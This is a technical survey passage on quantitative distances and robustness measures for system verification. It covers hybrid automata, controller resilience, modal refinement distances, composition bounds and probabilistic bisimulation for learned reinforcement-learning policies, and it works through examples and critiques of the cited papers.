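Henzinger and Otop show that model measuring also covers the robustness distance of Černý and colleagues, but this requires a translation. They compare trees that describe ways of playing the robustness game. A node has two successors if the implementation may commit an error there and one otherwise, and the cost of a tree depends on how often errors are permitted. The specification is a CTL formula about whether the resulting outputs are traces of the original specification.

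The paper states that the robustness distance equals 1 minus the measure. This cannot be exact, because I1 has a robustness distance of 1/3, which would require an irrational radius of log₂ 3 − 1, whereas a radius based on limit averages of whole-number weights is always rational. The proof relates the value of the game to the radius itself, before rescaling.

The robustness distance of an implementation therefore differs from the stability radius obtained by perturbing that implementation directly. With all four edits, I2 and S1 both have a radius of 1, but their robustness distances are 2/3 and 1.

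### Systems with continuous quantities

In physical systems, the perturbation is often a delay or a change in some quantity. *Model Measuring for Hybrid Systems* (Henzinger and Otop, 2014) extends the method to hybrid automata, whose states specify how fast each variable changes and whose transitions carry conditions on the variables.

The engineer adds a parameter p to some of these conditions. At p = 0 the automaton behaves like the original model, and raising p must only add behaviour. The radius is the largest p up to which no behaviour violates the specification. Because raising p never removes a violation, a program can find the radius by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

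The paper's example is a monitor that must keep the water in a tank between levels 0 and 13. It turns a pump off when the level reaches 10 and on when it falls to 5. The level rises by 1 per time unit when the pump is on and falls by 2 when it is off. The pump responds up to 2 time units late. With a delay of t, the level can rise to 10 + t and fall to 5 − 2t. The upper limit allows delays up to 3 and the lower limit allows delays up to 2.5, so the maximum delay can grow from 2 to 2.5, which gives a radius of 0.5.

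Henzinger and Otop prove that polynomial memory is enough for two classes of hybrid automata:

- In weighted timed automata, every variable is a clock, apart from one that adds up the cost. The radius can be computed exactly.
- In compact initialized rectangular automata, each variable changes at a rate between fixed bounds, and starts from a new value whenever those bounds change. The radius can be approximated to any precision.

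The water monitor, the paper's opening example, belongs to neither class because the level switches from rising to falling without starting from a new value. The theorem therefore does not cover it, although the calculation above is easy to do by hand. Both results apply only to finite behaviour, so they cannot handle a requirement that something happen infinitely often.

A pacemaker is an example of the first class. It must keep a patient's pulse between 60 and 70 beats per minute, and the engineer wants to know how late its sensor can report a heartbeat without breaking this requirement. The hypervisor intercepts each heartbeat and delays it by up to p time units before passing it to the pacemaker model, so the engineer does not have to change the model.

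Changing a constant inside a model is riskier. Henzinger and Otop describe a scheduler that gives a process 10 time units on the processor before another process takes over. The process alternates between instructions that take 2 and 3 units, so it always finishes an instruction exactly when its time is up.

If the engineer shortens the slice, the scheduler can interrupt a 3-unit instruction after 2 units. The instruction's clock keeps running while the process waits, so in the model the last unit of work happens while another process is using the same processor. The radius then applies to a machine that cannot exist. To prevent this, the scheduler must also reset the instruction's clock.

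A later version of the work, *Model measuring for discrete and hybrid systems* (Henzinger and Otop, 2017), adds a related problem, model repair. The problem is to find restrictions under which a model that violates its specification would satisfy it.

### Designing a controller for the largest disturbance

Control engineers usually describe a system by equations and a perturbation by a disturbance that acts at every step:

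x(k + 1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + d(k),

where x is the state, u is the controller's input and d is the disturbance. The resilience of the system is the largest ε such that it meets its specification whenever every component of every d(k) lies between −ε and ε. This is a stability radius in which the size of the disturbance serves as the distance.

*Maximally Resilient Controllers under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ait Si, Das and colleagues, 2025) computes the controller and ε together, so that the controller tolerates the largest possible disturbance. The method assumes that the equations are known, the starting state is fixed, and the specification covers a fixed number of steps. The designer chooses the form of the controller, for example a linear function of the state, and the method computes its coefficients.

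If the system and controller are linear and the specification gives a flat-sided region for each step, the problem becomes an optimization with polynomial constraints and no remaining uncertainty. In the test case, a robot starts at (0, 0.2), must be in one region at step 2 and in another from step 4 to step 6, and must stay inside a larger area throughout. The best linear controller that Ait Si and colleagues found tolerates disturbances of up to 0.0686.

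The value 0.0686 is a maximum only for controllers of the chosen form. The robot has no limit on its inputs, so a controller that uses a different rule at each step could always aim for the centre of the next region. The narrowest region is 0.55 across, so that controller would tolerate disturbances of up to 0.275, four times as much. The solver also searches only for local optima, and polynomial problems can have several, so a better linear controller may exist, but 0.0686 is still safe to rely on as a tolerance.

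For nonlinear systems, the method samples random disturbance sequences and finds the largest ε for which one controller handles all of them. A theorem then bounds the probability that a new random sequence of the same size breaks the specification. In a cruise-control example, a car has to reach a given distance and speed after three steps and another pair after four:

| Sampled sequences | Disturbance ε | Bound on the risk of violation (99% confidence) |
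|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.039 | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.0367 | 20.2% |
| 500 | 0.0305 | 4.6% |

Even the last row is much weaker than a stability radius, which rules out violations altogether. Each sequence has four steps with two components each, and these eight values were sampled uniformly. The chance that all eight come within 10 per cent of their limits is one in 100 million, so 500 samples are very unlikely to include the harshest disturbances.

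The resilience also depends on the units. An ε of 0.036 corresponds to an uncertainty of 0.072 metres per second in the speed of the car in front and about 98 newtons in the resistance to motion. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour would change the relative size of these two disturbances.

Related papers use the same definition under different assumptions. *Resilient and Effort-Optimal Controller Synthesis under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) adds a limit on the controller's inputs, which the robot example lacks. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) replaces discrete steps with continuous time and approximates the resilience from bounds on the system's path. *Computation of Feasible Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2025) computes a separate resilience value for each part of an interconnected system.

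### Measuring the margin of an existing controller

*Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers* (Ait Si, Girard and Saoud, 2026) determines how much disturbance an existing controller can tolerate without a redesign. It covers controllers built on a finite abstraction, which divides the continuous state space into cells. An algorithm selects safe inputs for each cell. The method again requires known equations, but the specification can cover infinitely many steps.

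For each cell and input, the method computes the set of states that the system can reach in one step. The margin is how far this set can expand before it leaves the region where it has to stay. For a safety requirement, the controller still has a safe input everywhere in this region. For a requirement to reach a target, the algorithm has already sorted the cells into layers by number of steps from the target, and the expanded set must stay within the next layer. The method also handles requirements to reach a region and remain there, or to return to it infinitely often.

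An earlier method by the same group allowed a disturbance only if it did not change which cells could come next. This is stricter than the specification requires. The two methods gave these largest margins for a simple moving object that has to stay within limits on its position and speed, with five possible inputs:

| Number of cells | Earlier method | Specification-aware method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0.118 | 0.899 |
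| 3,200 | 0.056 | 0.975 |
| 6,400 | 0.056 | 1.35 |
| 12,800 | 0.031 | 1.5 |

Smaller cells lower the margin in the earlier method because even a small disturbance can push the object into a different cell. They raise the margin in the new method because they describe the system's movements more accurately. Across all settings tested, the new margins were 6 to 54 times as large as the old ones.

These figures are the highest margins over all states and inputs, so they do not give the disturbance the controller can withstand in every state. In the same example, the margin falls to 0 in some states. For a mobile robot that has to avoid obstacles and keep returning to a region, the margins range from 0 to 0.7, with a mean of 0.0794. To guarantee safety under a disturbance of constant size, an engineer needs the smallest margin among all the states the disturbed system can reach.

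Ait Si and colleagues prove that the margin is the exact point at which their guarantee stops holding, but the controller may still succeed under a larger disturbance. In one simulation with a disturbance above the margin, the robot entered an obstacle. They present this as evidence that the margin is tight, but a single failed run shows only that this particular disturbance was too large.

The margin is therefore a lower bound on the largest disturbance the controller tolerates, and any disturbance that makes the controller fail gives an upper bound. When the system's equations are unavailable, as with many learned policies, a search for small disturbances that cause failure can give only the upper bound.

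## Comparing specifications and bounding the distance of a large system

Engineers can rarely compare the finished model of a large system directly with its specification. Bauer, Fahrenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Weighted Modal Transition Systems*, mention a communication system in a modern aeroplane that can have more than 10⁹⁰⁰ states, far too many for any tool to check as a whole. Engineers therefore work in steps, starting from a loose specification and replacing it with stricter ones until no choices remain. They often divide the work among components.

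Each step may depart slightly from the one before. To track these departures, engineers need a distance between two specifications. They also need rules for bounding the whole system's distance from the original specification, given the distances of the steps and components.

### Required and optional moves

An ordinary transition system can forbid behaviour but cannot require it. For example, the device that outputs only a satisfies S1, because nothing in S1 could require a b. A modal transition system has two kinds of transitions. An implementation has to include every must-transition, can include or omit the other may-transitions, and can do nothing else. Once every choice is made, the result is an ordinary transition system.

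In the weighted version, each label consists of an action and an interval of whole numbers, such as the time the action may take. An implementation picks one number from the interval. Bauer and colleagues use an email system as their example, and a version of it looks like this:

| From state | To state | Action | Time units | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | receive | 1 to 3 | must |
| 1 | 0 | deliver | 1 to 4 | must |
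| 1 | 2 | check | 0 to 5 | may |
| 2 | 0 | deliver | 1 to 4 | must |

Three implementations are faulty. The first can check an email forever without delivering it. The second never checks emails and takes 4 time units to receive each one. The third takes 5 time units to deliver an email that it has checked. A yes-or-no test rejects all three, although the last two are only one time unit outside the limits.

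### Modal refinement distance

The distance between two labels with the same action measures how far the first interval sticks out of the second:

d_label([x₁, y₁], [x₂, y₂]) = max(x₂ − x₁, y₁ − y₂, 0)

For example, the distance from [2, 4] to [1, 3] is 1, and the distance from [2, 3] to [1, 3] is 0. If the actions differ, the distance is infinite.

The modal refinement distance from a stricter specification S₁ to a looser one S₂ adds up these label distances with discounting. For states s₁ and s₂, d_modal(s₁, s₂) is the larger of two values:

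- sup over may-transitions of s₁, inf over may-transitions of s₂, of d_label(k₁, k₂) + λ · d_modal(t₁, t₂)
- sup over must-transitions of s₂, inf over must-transitions of s₁, of d_label(k₁, k₂) + λ · d_modal(t₁, t₂)

Here k₁ and k₂ are the labels of the two transitions, and t₁ and t₂ are the states they lead to. The top line checks that S₁ permits nothing that S₂ forbids, and the bottom line checks that S₁ requires everything that S₂ requires. If a transition has no counterpart, the inf is infinite. The distance between the specifications is the distance between their initial states.

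Suppose a team proposes a design that receives an email in 2 to 4 time units, delivers it in 1 to 4, and never checks it. Dropping the check costs nothing because the check was optional. With λ = 0.9, the equations are

d(0, 0) = 1 + 0.9 · d(1, 1)  and  d(1, 1) = 0 + 0.9 · d(0, 0),

so d(0, 0) = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. Setting both distances to infinity would also solve the equations, which is why the definition asks for the least solution.

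The distance in the other direction is infinite because the original specification permits a check that the design does not. There is no factor 1 − λ, as in Fahrenberg's other work.

The same calculation gives the three faulty implementations different distances from the specification. The distance is infinite for the one that can check forever, 5.26 for slow receiving, and λ²/(1 − λ³) ≈ 2.99 for slow delivery after a check. Slow delivery has a smaller distance than slow receiving because its error comes later in a longer cycle. Bauer and colleagues rank their versions of these faults in the same order.

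### Thorough refinement distance

The modal distance compares the two specifications state by state. The thorough refinement distance instead compares the sets of systems that implement them:

d_thorough(S₁, S₂) = sup over implementations I₁ of S₁ of [ inf over implementations I₂ of S₂ of d(I₁, I₂) ]

The distance d(I₁, I₂) between two implementations is a bisimulation distance, so each has to match the other's moves. In the email example, the worst implementation of the design takes 4 time units to receive each email. The closest implementation of the specification takes 3, so the thorough distance is also 5.26.

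The thorough distance answers the question an engineer usually has: if a team builds something that fits the new design, how far can it be from a system that fits the old specification? But it is hard to compute. Bauer and colleagues prove that even deciding whether it is below a given number takes exponential time in the worst case. They place the same decision for the modal distance in NP ∩ co-NP by turning it into a discounted game. (Their game lacks the correction for two moves per round, so its value is about 5 per cent too low for λ = 0.9.)

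The modal distance is useful because it is never smaller than the thorough distance. If I₁ is an implementation of S₁, each of its transitions corresponds to one in S₁, and the modal distance supplies a matching transition in S₂. Keeping each number in I₁ that lies inside the matching interval in S₂, and replacing every other number with the nearest endpoint, gives an implementation of S₂ whose distance from I₁ is at most d_modal(S₁, S₂).

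The gap between the thorough and modal distances can be infinite. Suppose one specification permits a coin and then permits, but does not require, a receipt. A second specification also permits the coin, but the coin leads either to a state where a receipt must follow or to a state where none can. Any implementation either offers a receipt after a given coin or does not, so every implementation of the first specification also implements the second, and the thorough distance is 0. The modal distance is infinite because it has to pair the state where the receipt is optional with one of the second specification's two states, and both pairings fail.

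This is the same difficulty as with the drinks machine, whose specification fixes the choice of drink too early. It cannot arise if S₂ is deterministic, meaning that no state has two transitions with the same action. Bauer and colleagues prove that the two distances are equal in that case.

A small distance also limits how much the properties of two specifications can differ. Bauer and colleagues give each formula of a simple modal logic a number instead of a truth value, where 0 means the formula holds exactly. A formula's number for S₁ exceeds its number for S₂ by at most d_modal(S₁, S₂). So if the email specification guarantees a property exactly, the proposed design violates it by at most 5.26.

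### Operations on specifications

Designers combine specifications as well as refine them. The most common operations behave differently once distances replace yes-or-no refinement:

| Operation | Purpose | Effect on distances |
|---|---|---|
| Widening | Loosen every interval by δ | The new specification is at most δ/(1 − λ) from the old one |
| Composition | Run two components together | At most the sum of the component distances |
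| Quotient | Specify a missing component | Keeps the distance exactly, under conditions |
| Conjunction | Impose two specifications at once | No upper bound |
| Determinization | Remove ambiguous transitions | Can increase the distance |

With δ = 1 and λ = 0.9, widening moves a specification by at most 10. However, a system within distance 10 of the original specification may not satisfy the widened one, because widening allows only a small error at each step, while the distance also allows one large error. For example, a system that takes 13 time units to receive its first email and then works perfectly is at distance 10 from the email specification, but the widened specification allows only 4 time units.

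Bauer and colleagues compose two components by adding their intervals, as when two tasks use one processor in turn. The quotient subtracts the existing component's interval from that of the overall specification. If a job may take 2 to 10 time units in total and an existing component takes 1 to 4, the missing component may take 1 to 6. If the existing component is deterministic and the distance of a proposed component from the quotient is finite, that distance equals the distance of the whole system from the overall specification.

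An example shows why that last condition matters. Suppose the job may take 3 to 5 time units and the existing component takes 0 to 4. If a new component always takes 2, the total is between 2 and 6, which is only 1 outside the limits. But no time range for the new component can guarantee a total between 3 and 5, so the quotient contains no transition for the job, and the new component is infinitely far from the quotient. Bauer and colleagues suggest relaxing the overall specification first. If the job may take 2 to 6 time units, the quotient allows exactly 2.

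Conjunction causes the most trouble, because a system can be close to each of two specifications but infinitely far from their conjunction. Suppose one specification permits backups of at most 1 hour, and another permits backups of between 3 and 4 hours. A system whose backup takes 2 hours is at distance 1 from each. But the intervals do not overlap, so the conjunction permits no backup, and the system is infinitely far from it. Bauer and colleagues prove that no definition of conjunction that keeps the ordinary yes-or-no meaning avoids this problem. In this example, widening both specifications by 1 hour before combining them helps, because both then permit a backup of exactly 2 hours.

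Determinization can lose accuracy because it merges branches. In an example by Bauer and colleagues, one branch of a specification has an error of 3 at the first step and another has the same error at the second step. The distance is 3, the value for the worse branch. After determinization, a single path contains both errors, and the distance rises to 3 + 3λ, or 5.7 for λ = 0.9.

*Compositionality for Quantitative Specifications* (Fahrenberg, Křetínský and colleagues, 2014) extends these results to specifications that require at least one of several moves. For example, after a request, a system might have to grant it or do more work. If two such specifications differ by one time unit in how long each piece of work may take, the distance between them is λ/(1 − λ), or 9 for λ = 0.9, because the work can continue forever. The paper also defines quotients for nondeterministic specifications.

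### Adding up the steps of a design

The triangle inequality bounds the loss over several design steps. For the correctness distance, Černý and colleagues prove it by combining two strategies. Let I be the implementation, D a detailed design and S the original specification. Player 2 has one good strategy for matching I with D and another for matching D with S. In the game between I and S, Player 2 keeps track of an imaginary run of D and answers each move in three stages:

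1. Player 1 outputs a letter, say b. The strategy for D picks an edge of D, which may really carry a different letter, say a.
2. The strategy for S answers that real letter, a, by picking an edge of S.
3. Player 2 follows that edge of S under the label b.

If neither strategy cheats in a round, the edge of S actually carries the letter b, and Player 2's answer incurs no penalty. Player 2 therefore incurs a penalty only in rounds where at least one strategy cheats, so the total is at most the sum of the two strategies' penalties. Černý and colleagues use strategies with finite memory, so the penalties eventually repeat and their averages can be added.

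The proof also shows why the bound can be loose. Cheats in the same round add at most one penalty for Player 2, and they can cancel out. For example, if I and S output only b while D outputs only a, then d(I, D) and d(D, S) are both 1, but d(I, S) = 0.

### Adding up the components

Components can run synchronously, where all of them take every step together with the same label, or asynchronously, where one component moves at a time. For synchronous composition, written ×, Černý and colleagues state the bound

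d(I₁ × I₂, S₁ × S₂) ≤ d(I₁, S₁) + d(I₂, S₂).

In particular, adding the same third component to both the implementation and the specification cannot increase the distance, because that component's distance from itself is 0.

For the bound to hold for the correctness distance, the cheating moves must be added to each component's specification before the components are combined. The definition in *Simulation Distances*, read literally, adds them afterwards, and then the bound can fail. Suppose an implementation outputs b forever, and its specification requires one a followed by any mixture of b's and c's. The implementation makes one error, so its limit-average distance is 0. Now suppose we add a third component that either outputs b forever or outputs one a and then c forever.

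The combined implementation still outputs b forever. But the specification and the third component share only the letter a at the start and only c after that, so the combined specification allows only one a followed by c's. If Player 2 can cheat only along the combined specification's edges, every round contains an error and the distance is 1. If the component's specification already includes the cheating moves, Player 2 can follow the a-edge under the label b while the third component takes its own b. The distance is then 0, as the bound requires.

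For asynchronous composition, written ‖, the limit-average bound is a weighted average:

d(I₁ ‖ I₂, S₁ ‖ S₂) ≤ α · d(I₁, S₁) + (1 − α) · d(I₂, S₂),

where α is the long-run share of steps that the first component takes. The table applies both bounds to a system with four components and invented distances.

| Component | Distance | Share of steps | Distance × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.010 |
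| Filter | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| Controller | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Logger | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 |
| Bound for the system | 0.57 (synchronous) | | 0.060 (asynchronous) |

The asynchronous bound of 0.06 relies on the shares. If nothing fixes the schedule, Player 1 can run the logger all the time, and the bound rises to 0.40.

The synchronous bound of 0.57 is valid, but the true distance could be much lower, or even 0, because the components must agree on every label and one may block another's worst run. Errors may also coincide. For example, three synchronous copies of I3, the device that outputs b forever, behave like a single copy. Their distance to three copies of S1 is 1/3, but the sum gives a bound of 1, which is uninformative because no distance can exceed 1.

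The sum is exact when the errors fall at different moments. Suppose one specification requires an a at the first step of every ten, another requires an a at the second step, and both allow anything at the other steps. Two synchronous components that output only b are each at distance 1/10, and together they are at distance 2/10.

The summed bound gets looser as the project grows. If ten synchronous components each go through three design steps, and every step adds 0.02, the bound for the whole system is 10 × 3 × 0.02 = 0.6. A summed bound is most useful when it is small, because it then guarantees that the system is close to its specification. A system with a large bound may also be close to its specification. The bound is therefore a poor basis for ranking two systems, since a design with more components can have the higher bound and the lower true distance.

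### Bounds from abstractions

Another way to handle a large system is to merge its states into groups and compare the smaller systems that result. An existential abstraction has a transition between two groups if at least one pair of their states has that transition. A universal abstraction has one only if every pair does. With ∃ and ∀ marking the two kinds, Černý and colleagues prove

d(I∀, S∃) ≤ d(I, S) ≤ d(I∃, S∀).

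For the upper bound, the abstraction gives Player 1 extra moves and takes moves away from Player 2, so the value of the game cannot fall. The abstraction for the lower bound does the opposite, so the value cannot rise.

As an example, we can merge states 1 and 2 of S1 into one group and compare the result with I3. In the existential abstraction, the group has a b-transition to itself because state 1 has a b-transition to state 2. The abstraction therefore allows b forever, and the lower bound is 0. In the universal abstraction, state 0 loses its b-transition because that transition leads to state 1 but not to state 2. Only the a-loop remains at state 0, so the upper bound is 1. The true distance is 1/3, but these bounds don't help to estimate it because every possible distance lies between 0 and 1.

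A less strict rule gives a better upper bound. It keeps a transition if every state in the first group has a transition with that label to some state in the second group. State 0 then keeps its b-transition, and the abstraction forbids two b's in a row. I3 is at distance 1/2 from it, so the bounds become 0 and 1/2. An engineer has to split the group again to narrow the bounds further. The inequalities also depend on knowing which transitions exist, and this is harder to establish for an abstraction learned from a policy's behaviour.

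### Systems with inputs and outputs

Ordinary simulation treats all labels alike, but inputs and outputs need opposite tests. A replacement component is safe if it accepts every input the old one accepted and produces only outputs the old one could produce. Under ordinary simulation, a component that refuses inputs looks correct because it has fewer behaviors for the specification to match.

Černý, Chmelík and colleagues (2012), in *Interface Simulation Distances*, change the game accordingly. In each round, Player 1 picks either an input that the specification accepts or an output that the implementation can produce. Player 2 has to match it in the other system, and pays for cheating. (The paper lists the specification first, so its d(IntA, Int1) becomes d(Int1, IntA) in the order used here.)

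In their main example, a designer has a requirement called IntA. It accepts input a or b. After a, the component may output c or e, and after b it may output c or d. A vendor offers three components:

| Component | Difference from IntA | Distance from IntA |
|---|---|---|
| Int1 | Refuses b; can output e | 1 |
| Int2 | Accepts a and b; can output e after b | 1/2 |
| Int3 | Refuses b; cannot output e | 1/2 |

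Ordinary simulation gives Int1 a distance of 0 because Int1 only accepts a and then outputs c or e, all of which IntA permits. In the interface game, Player 1 first plays the input b in IntA. Int1 has no such input, so Player 2 has to cheat by taking the a-transition. IntA is now in the state that follows b, while Int1 is in the state that follows a. Player 1 then plays the output e in Int1, which IntA does not permit after b, so Player 2 has to cheat again. This repeats forever, so every round contains an error.

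Int2 removes the input error and Int3 removes the output error, so each halves the distance. A designer using ordinary simulation would have accepted Int1 as perfect, although it is the worst of the three for any user who needs the input b.

The distance satisfies the triangle inequality, and connecting the same third interface to both systems does not increase it. For the second property, *Interface Simulation Distances* requires that cheating moves not use actions shared with the third interface. This rules out errors that change how the third interface moves, as happened in the example of the synchronous component that outputs only b.

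In a case study, the distance falls when the implementation retransmits a message before reporting failure. The specification describes a sender that may retransmit a message any number of times before it aborts. One implementation, SendOnce, reports a failure after one unsuccessful attempt, and another, SendTwice, after two. Reporting "fail" instead of "abort" counts as an error of 1. In the worst case, SendOnce repeats four actions: it accepts a message, transmits it, detects that the transmission failed, and reports the failure. One action in four is an error, so the distance is 1/4. SendTwice needs two more actions to transmit again and detect the second failure, so its distance is 1/6.

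The researchers then connected each sender to a model of the transmission medium, and the distances fell to 1/8 for SendOnce and 0 for SendTwice. A component's distance measured on its own can therefore include failures that its surroundings make impossible. The paper describes a medium that can fail at most twice in a row, but a distance of 0 for SendTwice requires one that never fails twice in a row.

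### A theory for any distance between traces

Many of these results have the same structure whether errors add up, only the largest one counts, or later ones count less. Fahrenberg, Axel Legay and others developed a general theory of these results. Like the games described earlier, it can start from any distance between traces.

The main requirement is a rule for computing the distance one step at a time. Let σ and τ be traces with first labels σ₀ and τ₀, and let σ′ and τ′ be what remains after those labels. The engineer needs a function F such that

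d(σ, τ) = F(σ₀, τ₀, d(σ′, τ′)).

For the discounted sum, F(x, y, r) = d_label(x, y) + λr. For the discounted maximum, F(x, y, r) = max(d_label(x, y), λr). The simulation distance is then the least solution of

d(s, t) = sup over moves of s to s′ with label x of [ inf over moves of t to t′ with label y of F(x, y, d(s′, t′)) ].

Replacing F changes how errors combine without changing the rest of the equation. The limit average needs more information, because the weight of a new error depends on how many steps came before it. *Compositionality for Quantitative Specifications* therefore stores the average for every finite length, then takes the lim inf of these averages.

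Fahrenberg works through an example in which one system outputs 3 and then either 11 or 5. The other outputs either 3 and then 5, or 4 and then 15. Both take a step of weight 0 and start again. With λ = 0.9, the distances from the first system to the second are:

| Comparison | Discounted maximum | Discounted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 3.6 | 17.0 |
| Simulation game | 5.4 | 19.9 |

If the first system outputs 3 and 11 every time, the closest trace of the other system repeats 4 and 15. In the game, Player 2 must choose between 3 and 4 before learning whether 11 or 5 comes next. Choosing 4 risks an error of 10 at the next step, so Player 2 chooses 3 and accepts an error of 6.

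Changing what Player 1 may do extends the theory to other comparisons. Fahrenberg and colleagues obtain a series of distances by limiting how often Player 1 may switch from one system to the other. The series runs from the simulation distance, when no switches are allowed, to the bisimulation distance, when there is no limit.

Composition bounds also carry over, but they need not be sums. Suppose there is a function P for which

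F(k ⊕ k′, ℓ ⊕ ℓ′, P(r, r′)) ≤ P(F(k, ℓ, r), F(k′, ℓ′, r′))

for all labels k, k′, ℓ and ℓ′ and all distances r and r′, where ⊕ combines the labels of two components. Fahrenberg shows that the distance of the composed system is then at most P applied to the component distances. An engineer can check this condition on single labels without looking at the systems themselves.

For example, if the components work one after another, their times add up, and P is addition for the discounted sum. If they work in parallel and each step ends when the slowest component finishes, ⊕ takes the larger of the two times, and P can be the maximum for the discounted maximum. In that case, if ten components are each within one second of their specifications, the system is within one second of its own specification, whereas adding the distances would only give a bound of ten seconds.

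## Measuring a learned policy

The distances described so far all start from a written model of the implementation, which a policy learned by reinforcement learning doesn't come with. Such a policy is usually a neural network that maps a description of the current state to an action, and nothing in the network describes what the action will lead to. To measure the policy against a specification, an engineer first has to combine it with the environment it acts in.

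### A policy and its environment as one system

Reinforcement learning usually describes the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. A policy π chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s). Together, the policy and the MDP form a Markov chain with the transition probabilities

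P_π(s′ | s) = sum over actions a of π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

The engineer then labels each state with the propositions from the specification that hold there, such as "collision" or "goal reached". Each run of the chain now produces a trace. (The labels here belong to states, but moving each state's label onto its outgoing transitions gives the earlier format.)

For example, let a mean that a valve is closed and b that it is open, and let S1 again forbid more than two b's in a row. A policy orders the valve to close at every step, but the valve sticks open with probability 0.01 each time, whether it was open or closed before. If the engineer keeps every possible transition of this two-state chain but drops the probabilities, the result is an ordinary transition system whose correctness distance from S1 is 1/3. This is the same distance as for I3, which outputs only b, because the valve could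 stick open at every step. With the given probabilities, however, the valve takes about a million steps, on average, to break the rule for the first time. A distance for learned policies therefore usually has to account for the probabilities.

Three obstacles remain even then. First, the states are often continuous. In CartPole, a standard test in which a cart balances a pole, a state is four real numbers. Second, the policy is a neural network, too large for most verification algorithms. Third, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) are usually unknown, because the engineer has only a simulator that produces one random next state at a time. One way around these obstacles is to learn a small finite model and verify that. The other is to treat the policy as a black box and search for conditions under which it fails.

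### Probabilistic bisimulation distance

A small model is useful only if it behaves almost like the original, and the standard measure of this is the probabilistic bisimulation distance. Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, define it as the least solution of two equations:

- d_bis(s, t) = 1 if s and t have different labels
- d_bis(s, t) = min over couplings ω of [ sum over u and v of ω(u, v) · d_bis(u, v) ] otherwise

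As in the masking game with probabilities, a coupling pairs the random outcomes of the two systems. Here ω(u, v) is the probability that s moves to u while t moves to v. The pairing that attains the minimum keeps the two chains as similar as possible.

Suppose one person tosses a fair coin until it lands on tails, and another does the same with a coin that lands on tails with probability 5/8. The best coupling gives both coins tails with probability 1/2, both heads with probability 3/8, and tails for the biased coin alone with probability 1/8. In the last case the labels differ, so the distance is 1. If both coins show heads, the situation repeats. Hence

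d = 1/8 + (3/8) · d,

which gives d = 1/5.

As in the game metrics of de Alfaro, Majumdar and colleagues, the distance between two states limits how much the probability of an event such as a collision can differ between them. So if a small model collides with probability 0.02 and lies at distance 0.05 from the real system, the real system collides with probability at most 0.07. The distance d_bis compares a system only with its own model, and the engineer uses the specification only when checking the small model.

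### Learning a small model

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, learn such a model from simulated runs. Their system has three main parts:

- An encoder turns each real state s into a short string of bits, φ(s). Some of the bits are the labels of s, so the encoder never merges states with different labels.
- A small MDP has these strings as its states, with learned rewards and transition probabilities.
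- A distilled policy imitates the original policy but sees only the string.

The bits in each string are not independent, so predicting them separately can give wrong probabilities. In one example, the first bit marks the goal and the second marks danger. The true chain moves to the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise to one of two dangerous states. A model that predicts each bit separately gives the goal state a probability of only 3/16, and gives probability 1/4 to nonexistent states that are both goal and danger. The researchers therefore predict the bits in order, conditioning each on the earlier ones.

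Training reduces several errors at once. One is the error in reconstructing real states from their strings. Another is the difference between the states the original policy visits in the long run and those the distilled policy visits in the small model. The remaining two are the local losses, which measure how wrong the small model is about a single step:

- L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the predicted one.
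- L_P is the average Wasserstein distance between the real next state, after encoding, and the predicted next state.

The Wasserstein distance is the least total work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. It uses the same minimum over couplings as d_bis.

The local losses bound the distance between each real state and its string. If the averages are taken over the states that the distilled policy visits in the long run, then

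average of d_bis(s, φ(s)) ≤ (L_R + λ · L_P) / (1 − λ).

This is the discounted version of the distance. It divides by 1 − λ because the small model can make a new error at every step. A second bound covers two real states with the same string. It multiplies the right-hand side by 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂), where ξ(s) is the long-run frequency of visits to s, so it is very weak for rarely visited states.

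Both bounds apply to the distilled policy, not to the original network. An engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy the distilled policy.

Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control tasks. They computed the discounted probability of failure in each small model, with λ = 0.99. Failure meant reaching an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not settling in a safe region in Pendulum. The last column is calculated from the published losses using the formula above.

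| Task | States in the small model | L_P | Failure value | Bound on the average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 0 | 39 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 0.002 | 68 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 0.070 | 15 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 0.035 | 56 |

Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 15 or more gives no information about the real system. Even if the rewards were perfect, a bound of 0.05 with λ = 0.99 would require an L_P of about 0.0005, and the best value in the table is 260 times as large. The failure value of 0 for MountainCar therefore holds for the small model but does not prove that the real car always reaches its goal.

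The failure values are also discounted, so they understate the probability of late failures. A failure at step 200 has a weight of 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. If all of CartPole's failures came at that step, a value of 0.032 would mean a failure probability of 24 per cent.

The experiments support the small models better than the bounds do. The distilled policies scored about as well in the real tasks as the originals, and sometimes better, and training took up to ten times fewer steps than with the group's previous method. The average discounted return in the real task differed from the return computed in the small model by only 0.04 for LunarLander but by 4.3 for Pendulum. This comparison is a useful check, but it covers rewards, not failures. The researchers also found it laborious to distil policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots.

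### States that the policy rarely visits

The same group later removed the separate distillation step by training the policy and the small model together (Delgrange, Avni and colleagues, 2024, *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*). They divided a large environment into rooms and trained policies to leave each room by a given exit without hitting an obstacle. An algorithm then used the success probabilities from the small models to plan a route. In a grid world with moving obstacles, an ordinary deep reinforcement learning algorithm never learned to reach a distant target. The combined controller reached it with high probability, and its observed success rates were close to the predicted ones.

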